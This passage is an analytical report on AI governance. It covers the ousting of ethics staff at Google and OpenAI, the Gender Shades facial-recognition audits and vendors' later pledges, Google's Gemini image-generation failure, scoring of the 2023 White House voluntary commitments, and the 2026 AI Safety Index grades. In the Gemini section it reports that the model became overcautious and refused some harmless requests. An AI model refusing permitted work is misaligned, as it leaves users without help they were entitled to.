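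In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to the Brazilian report *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). By August of that year, Sara Johansen of Stanford, one of the council's original eight members (Digital Watch, *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*), had become OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy (OpenAI, *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*, 2026). She may well have more influence on products as an employee than she had before, but the council has one fewer member who does not depend on OpenAI for a salary.

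### Reviewers on the payroll

Employees learn about a product earlier than any outside council, and a company can require their approval before launch. But the company also decides whether they keep their jobs, and when a critic leaves, outsiders often cannot determine why.

The best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team until December 2020. She had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudice they absorb from training text. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a last-minute video meeting that Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, called with her in late November. Google wanted Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not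 tell her, she would arrange a date to leave.

Google replied that it was accepting Gebru's resignation immediately, and objected to an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers too late and ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described. Members of her team answered that Google did not normally enforce the review deadline.

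The two accounts agree that Google tried to keep its name off the paper and that Gebru had set conditions for staying. They differ on whether that amounted to resigning. Her description is the more natural one, because Google ended her employment at once when she had proposed to discuss a date. She could not block a product, so her main means of influence was publishing, which required Google's permission. The paper appeared in 2021 anyway, and the dispute brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had.

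A similar disagreement surrounds OpenAI's adult mode. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products, told colleagues that she opposed the feature. OpenAI fired her in January 2026. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she calls "absolutely false". OpenAI also says her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. No public evidence settles the dispute. But her colleagues almost certainly noticed the timing, and a dismissal can discourage others from objecting, whatever the reason for it.

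Companies can weaken internal review by cutting a whole team rather than targeting one reviewer. Microsoft had an Office of Responsible AI, which set its rules, and an expert committee called Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research). *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of critical essays, cites Microsoft's claim that it put its principles into practice through these two bodies. A third group, the ethics and society team, helped product designers apply the rules. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft cut that team from about 30 people to about seven in 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. Microsoft kept the Office and the committee, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company.

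According to Platformer, an executive told the team after the 2022 cut that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. That is unusually direct evidence of speed taking priority over review. It is less relevant to the final layoff, which was part of 10,000 job cuts across Microsoft. The company may have had more reviewers in total by then, but former team members said designers often did not know how the Office's principles applied to their products, and explaining this had been the team's job.

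In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of privacy and social risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most launches. Under the new system, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements to meet. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human reviewers for new and complex ones. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

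Human review at Meta had its own failures. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that an internal document setting standards for the company's chatbots permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, though they could have blocked this rule. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were wrong and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them only after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, 44 state and territorial attorneys general sent a warning to Meta and other AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered several of them to hand over information about chatbots and children.

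### What ethics staff say about their work

Evidence about this work comes from interviews with people who do it at many companies, as well as from disputes that reached the press. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 professionals for *Owning Ethics*, an early study published in 2019. The interviewees' formal job was to deal with ethics at well-known companies or across the industry. The researchers focused on daily practice more than stated principles. They found that these "ethics owners" respond to outside pressure on the company while working within its assumptions. The researchers call one of these assumptions market fundamentalism, the view that the company exists to make money and should not pursue an ethics initiative that cuts into profits.

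For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 ethics workers and observed industry workshops and training programmes. Coworkers mostly responded well to the ethics workers' aims, but little changed. Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, meaning that a company adopts a policy without changing its everyday practice. Teams worked towards launch dates, and managers rewarded measurable results, which ethics work rarely produces. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Because ethics staff had little authority, they had to persuade people one by one, and they took a personal risk each time they raised a problem.

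A newer study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), draws on interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in the United States. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, when the industry was laying off staff and rushing to release products like ChatGPT. The interviewees had little formal power over products. They made progress by presenting an ethical problem as a product defect or as something regulators would soon ask about. This works for a speech recogniser that fails for some accents, because fixing it also improves the product, but it works much less well for a product that functions perfectly and perhaps should not exist, such as the Taser drone.

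All three samples are small and consist of people who agreed to talk about their own jobs. *Minimum Viable Ethics* also left out legal and policy teams, who may have more power to delay a launch. Product managers might describe the same meetings differently. The studies explain why a company can employ sincere ethics staff, treat them politely and still release much the same products, but they cannot show how often advice succeeds.

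### When advice changed a decision

Advice had its clearest effect before a chief executive had taken a public position. Axon had not put facial recognition into its cameras when the board reported in 2019, so it could hold back without embarrassment. Once Smith had announced Taser drones and Altman had announced adult mode, following the advice meant a public retreat. Both companies did retreat, but only after people who could hurt their finances or reputation had also objected. Early advice can still fail, as it did when Axon's board voted against the drone several weeks before Smith announced it.

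A binding vote is a stronger protection, if the people who hold it are willing to use it. Google's committee used its vote to keep the company out of credit scoring. No outside council described here had a binding vote. Companies can argue for withholding one because directors, unlike advisers, answer to shareholders and courts for what the company sells. That argument has some force, but it doesn't justify keeping the advice secret.

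Axon's board could not block anything, but publishing its 2019 findings still helped. When the company returned to facial recognition, journalists knew what had changed and whom to ask. The public learned of the OpenAI council's unanimous objection only because somebody told a newspaper. Other such objections may never have leaked, and advisers may have quietly talked companies out of bad ideas, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often advice works. OpenAI could easily improve the record by publishing its council's opinion before launching a feature that the members oppose. The company would still make the final decision, and parents would know what the experts had told it.

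## Facial recognition and the promise of inclusive AI

*Minimum Viable Ethics* reports that ethics staff said they made progress when they could present a problem as a product defect. In 2018 two outside researchers did this with three companies by measuring how often their commercial software misread faces, breaking the results down by sex and skin colour, and naming the companies. All three released better versions within months. Two of them, Microsoft and IBM, joined Amazon in 2020 in promising to limit or stop their sales of facial recognition, but the record on those promises is more mixed.

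### The Gender Shades audit

Police mostly want facial recognition software for identification, which means searching a database for other photographs of the same person. Gender classification is a cruder task, in which the software labels a face male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers. Gebru, whose dispute with Google came later, worked for Microsoft at the time, so she was auditing her own employer's product.

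None of the companies' documentation gave the classifier's accuracy on existing test sets. Those sets might have overstated the software's accuracy anyway, since lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one and 86 per cent of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries partly because many women sit in their parliaments. A dermatologist gave the definitive label for each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

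"Gender Shades" reports tests of three commercial gender classifiers, run in April and May 2017. The classifiers were right about 87.9 to 93.7 per cent of all faces, which a company could have advertised as ready for the market. But IBM's classifier was wrong about 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Across the three products, darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits and at least 61 per cent of the mistakes.

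The gap remained when the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the parliament had members of every skin type. Portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which might have explained the gap. In the South African portraits, Microsoft's classifier misclassified only darker-skinned women. The study could not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that facial shape, or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, might be part of the cause.

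### What the companies did next

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same three companies and added Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small facial recognition company (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the percentage of faces each product misclassified.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
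|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |

In 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's systems misclassified no lighter-skinned men. On darker-skinned women, Amazon's error rate was about the same as IBM's and Face++'s had been before the first audit named them. This suggests that the audit caused the named companies to improve, but it is not proof, since nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The timing also supports the audit's influence, as IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent it their results, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about 190 days.

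The audit had this effect because it let people rank companies against one another, which a principle such as "avoid unfair bias" does not. The companies received the results in December 2017, with the names removed, and knew that publication was coming. In February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the findings and named the companies. From then on, any company that did nothing risked looking worse than its competitors at the next test. IBM published its principles for trust and transparency that May, after it had released the improved classifier.

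A repeatable test also made the companies' replies easier to check. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, against the 17 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Customers can decide which figure matters to them because both sides explained their methods. The researchers had also kept their set of portraits private between the two tests, so the companies could not train on it. The companies could still have built a similar set from the published description, and some of the improvement may not carry over to other faces.

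It helped that the companies had a commercial reason to fix the problem. Overall error on the portraits fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, improving the product for customers in general. But the fix imposed on other people, because IBM assembled a large collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose subjects had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

Software that classified gender more accurately could still be unsafe for identifying suspects, because a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, evaluated 189 face-matching algorithms. In comparisons of two photographs, they produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

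### Three promises in June 2020

IBM announced on 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition. In a letter to Congress, it opposed the use of the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Amazon followed two days later with *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, saying it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had not been selling the technology to police and would not do so until there was a national law, as Michigan Public (2020) reported.

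Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits the audits with exposing the bias, and also cites years of pressure from campaigners and investors. The protests over Floyd's death probably explain the timing. Unlike the technical repairs of 2018, these promises meant giving up sales.

Microsoft's promise has lasted because the company tied it to Congress passing a law, which Congress has still not done. Mills's *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026) reports that five members of Congress reintroduced a bill on 25 September 2026 that would ban federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems. Microsoft's Azure terms still forbid any use of its facial recognition by or for US police departments. Microsoft added further restrictions in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, which required customers to apply for access and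 announced that the company was retiring features that inferred emotion, age or gender. *Gender Shades* had audited the gender classification feature.

Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that Microsoft also turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. However, the ban in the Azure terms applies only to police in the United States. Police elsewhere can apply for access like other customers.

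Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021. ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension but warned that the dangers had not changed. The moratorium is still in the terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published in May 2026. It bars only "police departments" from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it makes an exception for missing persons. The same terms set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use the feature in criminal investigations, such as requiring a trained person to examine each match independently. Amazon evidently allows some agencies that are not police departments to use face comparison in such investigations.

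Disputes have tested that wording. In January 2024 the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon denied to Computer Weekly that it had relaxed the moratorium, and said the software had many features unrelated to faces. A former employee, Charles Forrest, claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to police in the UK. Amazon says it has kept its word worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

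The third dispute concerns an Israeli military department. Leaked documents, which the *Guardian* reported in November 2026, indicate that it uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents do not show what accuracy settings or human checks applied, or whether a match led to any particular arrest. Truzman (2026), writing for an advocacy group that monitors coverage of Israel, complains in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool* that the newspaper never explained what the tool can and cannot do. That is a fair question about the harm, but it doesn't affect the point about the pledge, which never mentioned armies. Amazon said it could not see what its customers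 run, and a company in that position will struggle to enforce any limit on use.

IBM's promise sounded the most final but has held up the least well. In 2023 the company signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a biometrics platform. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* found that the platform starts with fingerprints and later adds facial matching, first for immigration officers and then for police. The contract runs until June 2028, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site. IBM's 2020 letter was no longer on its website when it signed the contract, and web archives suggest the company removed it in early 2022, as TechSpot reported.

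IBM denies any conflict, saying that the platform is not general-purpose, cannot process video and is therefore unsuited to picking faces out of a crowd. The distinction is real, and the 2020 letter did say "general purpose". But the platform can compare one face with a whole database, so by its own description IBM went back to the kind of work it had warned about. As Wilding points out, IBM said in September 2020 that this form of matching was the most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling and other abuses.

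### What police used instead

Police use of facial recognition in Britain shows how little three companies could change by withholding their technology. British forces mainly buy from specialists such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the science and technology office of the UK Parliament. In 2024, live facial recognition cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales, and police also ran more than 250,000 searches with images from sources such as security cameras and phones. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces were using live cameras, and the government plans to extend them to all. Newer suppliers have also entered the market. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that Essex Police used a live system from Corsight until the force paused deployments.

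The problem that *Gender Shades* described turned up again in one of these products. National Physical Laboratory tests published in December 2025 found that the Cognitec software used to search the national police database made more errors for women, older people and people with darker skin. At one setting, POST reports, the rate of false matches was highest for Black women, at 9.9 per cent. Biometric Update reports in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the police were running an old version, and that Cognitec says later ones have much less bias.

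Public measurement had pushed Microsoft to improve its product in about six months. In Britain, tests in 2022 had already found that the police system performed differently across groups, but the data regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only a week before it responded publicly in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police forces had lobbied to use the biased system, as Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office has bought a replacement, which it expected to put into service in 2026. An audit exerts much less pressure when the buyer keeps the results private and the people the software misidentifies are not the customers.

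The bias is not inevitable. The same laboratory found no difference between demographic groups in an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office uses, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. Supporters of the technology can also point to the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, and 962 arrests followed. Home Office research found that 64 per cent of the public supported police use.

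Some critics would object even to a system that made no errors. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. For him, a more accurate system is just better at surveillance. Accuracy still matters to anyone the police wrongly arrest. Mills reports that in 2026 the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, filed two suits over such arrests, in Maryland and Florida. But an audit like *Gender Shades* can only show whether a tool works equally well for everyone, not whether a company should sell it.

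### Google's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Image generators learn from pictures on the internet and tend to repeat the stereotypes in them, for instance by showing most doctors as white men. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Within three weeks users were posting its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in 1943 German uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February.

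Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained in a blog post the next day that the tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people was plainly inappropriate. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable".

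Google had a sensible aim but tested the product badly. Its co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing", and testing a few dozen historical prompts would probably have exposed it. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, which may explain the haste, though no public document shows that anyone cut testing short to meet a deadline. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks, but it took six months, and Google first brought it back only for some paying users.

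### The argument over fair output

The fairness of a gender classifier is relatively easy to measure because its label for a face can be wrong. Fairness is harder to measure in an image generator because a request for a picture of "a doctor" has no single correct result. The generator could match the actual demographics of doctors in a particular country, show an even mix, or reproduce the mix in its training data.

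Those who favour adjusting the output argue that leaving the model alone is also a choice, and that it repeats the biases of old photographs. Raghavan gave the example of a request for a picture of football players. Gemini's users live all over the world, and many would reasonably want to see people like themselves. Opponents reply that a company should give people what they asked for. In their view, Google secretly replaced the user's request with its own idea of how society ought to look, and a company willing to do that with pictures may do it with facts.

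The opponents were right about the soldiers, because an accurate picture of them has to match the historical record. Their case is weaker for the doctor, because no default is neutral. A company can partly answer the objection by disclosing its default and letting users change it.

The US government has sided with the opponents. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites altered pictures of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers as evidence of the problem. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommends that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

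The order applies only to federal purchases. It permits ideological judgements that the user asks for or can readily see, which comes close to the remedy of disclosing the default. It also does not forbid companies from measuring whether their software fails more often on darker skin, and misreading a third of one group's faces is hard to reconcile with truth-seeking. Even so, a company that wants government contracts now has a reason to avoid the word "inclusive", and perhaps to do less of the work it once described that way, a change that outsiders would find difficult to detect.

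### Languages and the New Delhi commitments

Elsewhere, governments still explicitly ask for inclusion. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading AI companies endorsed two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, they agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, to help governments study the effects on jobs and skills. Under the second, on inclusion, they promised to strengthen the testing of AI systems in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported.

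India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of "inclusive and responsible AI" and named several Indian signatories, including Sarvam and Soket. He described the other signatories only as "leading frontier AI companies", according to Outlook Business's *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

Language performance suits a measurable pledge because a company can ask its model the same medical questions in English and in Tamil and count the wrong answers, much as Buolamwini and Gebru counted misclassified faces. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix failures in Tamil, which are product defects in a very large market. But the commitment is to strengthen testing, so a company could find that its model does badly in Tamil, release it anyway, and still keep its promise. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any signatory has published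 results under the commitment. The 2018 audit worked because outsiders ran the test and published the scores with the companies' names, and a promise to test more does not require a company to allow either.

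## The 2023 White House commitments and the scores companies earned

In July 2023, well before the New Delhi summit, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies had joined a year later. This time four outside researchers published scores that named the companies, and they found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised. But they counted only what each company had published, so a low score may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence.

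### How the White House obtained the commitments

In April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to discuss the security risks of their tools. She also urged them to consider watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated pictures or sound so that software can recognise them, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. In May President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies asked for another meeting on cyber threats. The administration also consulted twenty other governments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

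Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments on 21 July 2023. On 12 September the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI had joined them. Apple signed in July 2024.

Little is publicly known about who drafted the commitments or what the companies asked for, but the text changed between July and September. In the July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders might never have released a model that the promises covered. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

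The September text also acknowledged that companies have different responsibilities depending on their part in developing AI. It limited testing to the dangers relevant to a model's abilities and use, and made information sharing subject to privacy law and contracts. Several of the new signatories mainly sell software to other businesses, so they may well have asked for these changes.

### What the companies promised, and for how long

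The companies committed to attacking their own models to find weaknesses (a practice called red-teaming), with help from outside experts. They would share information about dangers with governments and one another, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, report publicly on each major new model, and prioritize research on harms such as bias. The last commitment was to use AI on problems like cancer and climate change.

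None of the eight commitments obliged a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. A company could find a serious danger, publish the finding and still release the model. Pause commitments came later, in the companies' own safety frameworks.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until there were "regulations covering substantially the same issues". The clause sets no end date, so the promises should have outlasted the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025. It also does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. California's Senate Bill 53 overlaps with the commitments on testing and reporting, but it is about catastrophic risk, so it hardly replaces the promise to watermark images. A company that wanted to drop the commitments could still argue that the law had replaced them.

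The White House described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. The Associated Press pointed out in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow…* (2023) that some commitments called for outside oversight without naming who would do it or hold the companies to account. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, acknowledged there was no set response if a company fell short. He promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government", according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. But a later administration had no duty to do the same.

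### Seoul and the promise to publish a framework

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said in July 2023 that the White House commitments created a model for other governments to follow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards*. Ten months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were xAI, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

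The Seoul commitments also contained eight promises, on managing risk, accountability and openness. One required each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which was much easier to check than anything in the White House text. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI have published one, as has xAI, six months late. By the end of 2025, METR had found twelve frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing that METR counted. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, which also urged Mistral to publish a full one.

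Setting a deadline for a named document made it possible to tell which companies were late, but did nothing to improve the document's quality, as xAI's limit on lying had already shown.

### How researchers turned the promises into scores

The White House commitments had no such deadline, and terms like "protecting children" were hard for outsiders to test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored sixteen companies on them. Each indicator came from a phrase in the text and had its own criteria. A company got one point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence to meet the criteria, and zero otherwise.

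The researchers accepted only documents that a company had released by 31 December 2024, such as policies, technical reports and blog posts. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled the evidence used to score it. They searched by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find documents they had missed.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363. The whole group settled the rest by discussion. Two people who each gave points to half the items at random would agree about half the time, so agreement on three-quarters is moderate, although the paper calls it substantial. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little.

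For indicators about a particular model, the researchers used each company's flagship. They used o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft, although Phi-4 was a small model well behind the strongest of its time. The July text that Microsoft had signed applied only to models beyond the industry frontier, so Microsoft could fairly say that some of the promises did not cover Phi-4.

### One indicator worked through

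The commitment on security includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it had described controls specifically for weights that limited access to staff who needed it for their work. Controls on data or code did not count.

OpenAI earned the point because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Cohere had published a statement that only employees who needed access for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. It got zero because access to infrastructure is not the same as access to weights. Anthropic also got zero, because its safety framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say they restricted access to weights.

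Anthropic is unlikely to have let every employee copy its models. It earned a point on the neighbouring cybersecurity indicator for describing two-party controls, which stop anyone from acting alone, as a way to protect its weights. A reader could reasonably count those controls as a limit on access too. With one more point, Anthropic would have tied with OpenAI for first place.

Google's point is doubtful for the opposite reason. The researchers awarded it for a general statement that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes, which is close to what earned Cohere a zero. They found nothing about how Google protected the weights of its Gemini models during training. Both decisions are defensible, but they show how much a score can depend on the wording of one security document.

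### What the companies scored

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83 per cent). Apple came last with four (13 per cent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score (%) | Companies at zero (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35 | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53 | 0 |
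| Security of model weights | 3 | 17 | 11 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34 | 8 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55 | 0 |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35 | 5 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

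The high average for watermarking is misleading because any company whose flagship model produced no sound or pictures automatically got all four points, which added 13 percentage points to its total. The seven companies whose models did produce sound or pictures still averaged 84 per cent.

Automatic points also affect the most quoted result, the 17 per cent average for security. That average counts Palantir as one of eleven companies at zero, but in their detailed scores the researchers gave it full marks because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. Using that score raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies at zero. Palantir also received automatic points for watermarking, so half of its 14 points were for promises that did not apply to it.

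The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 42.5. Both groups had at least fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Inflection's result supports this explanation, since it also signed in July but scored only 37 per cent, much like the September group. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and membership alone earned two of the information-sharing points. The gap probably reflects the size of these companies and their focus on frontier models more than any benefit of signing early.

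### Does the study measure disclosure or conduct?

The main objection to these scores is that a company can keep a promise without publishing anything about it. This matters most for security, where secrecy can be prudent because a detailed account of who can reach a model's weights might help a thief. Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI also scored zero on security, although the researchers assessed them on flagship models that anyone could download. The commitment covers unreleased weights, and theft is no longer a danger once a company has released them.

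Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without showing it, and that only the commitment to public reporting required publication. But they argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made high-profile promises and have spoken in favour of transparency. One of the stated aims was to earn the public's trust, which is difficult without disclosure. The researchers also point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

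The researchers' reply is convincing for testing and reporting. Their case is slightly stronger than they claim, because the red-teaming commitment also requires companies to disclose their testing and safety procedures. A company that published no such information about a model covered by the text broke this commitment. The average of 64 per cent for public reporting is therefore the study's best evidence of broken promises. The reply is much weaker for security, because the companies agreed to protect their model weights but did not promise to describe how.

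A high score can mislead as well. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The public could not have learned from these partnerships about the chatbot rules that Reuters exposed eight months after the cut-off date.

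The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. FedScoop reported that a White House official told reporters in 2023 that some of the commitments would change what the companies were already doing. That seems doubtful for security, since the companies had an interest in protecting their intellectual property anyway, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser noted. Companies might also have tested and documented their models because customers asked them to.

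Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success, suit each company's role, and require each company to report publicly on what it did, perhaps after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the steps it has taken on each commitment. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to check, though the company still chooses what to put on it. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, but it had never specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

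### Grades from seven experts

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge both whether a company does safety work and how good that work is. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence available up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

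| Company | Overall grade | Average | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The industry scored worst on "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive efforts, including research into how models work internally, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also graded xAI lower overall than two Chinese companies that had no safety framework, so a company can evidently keep its Seoul promise without convincing many experts that its models are safe.

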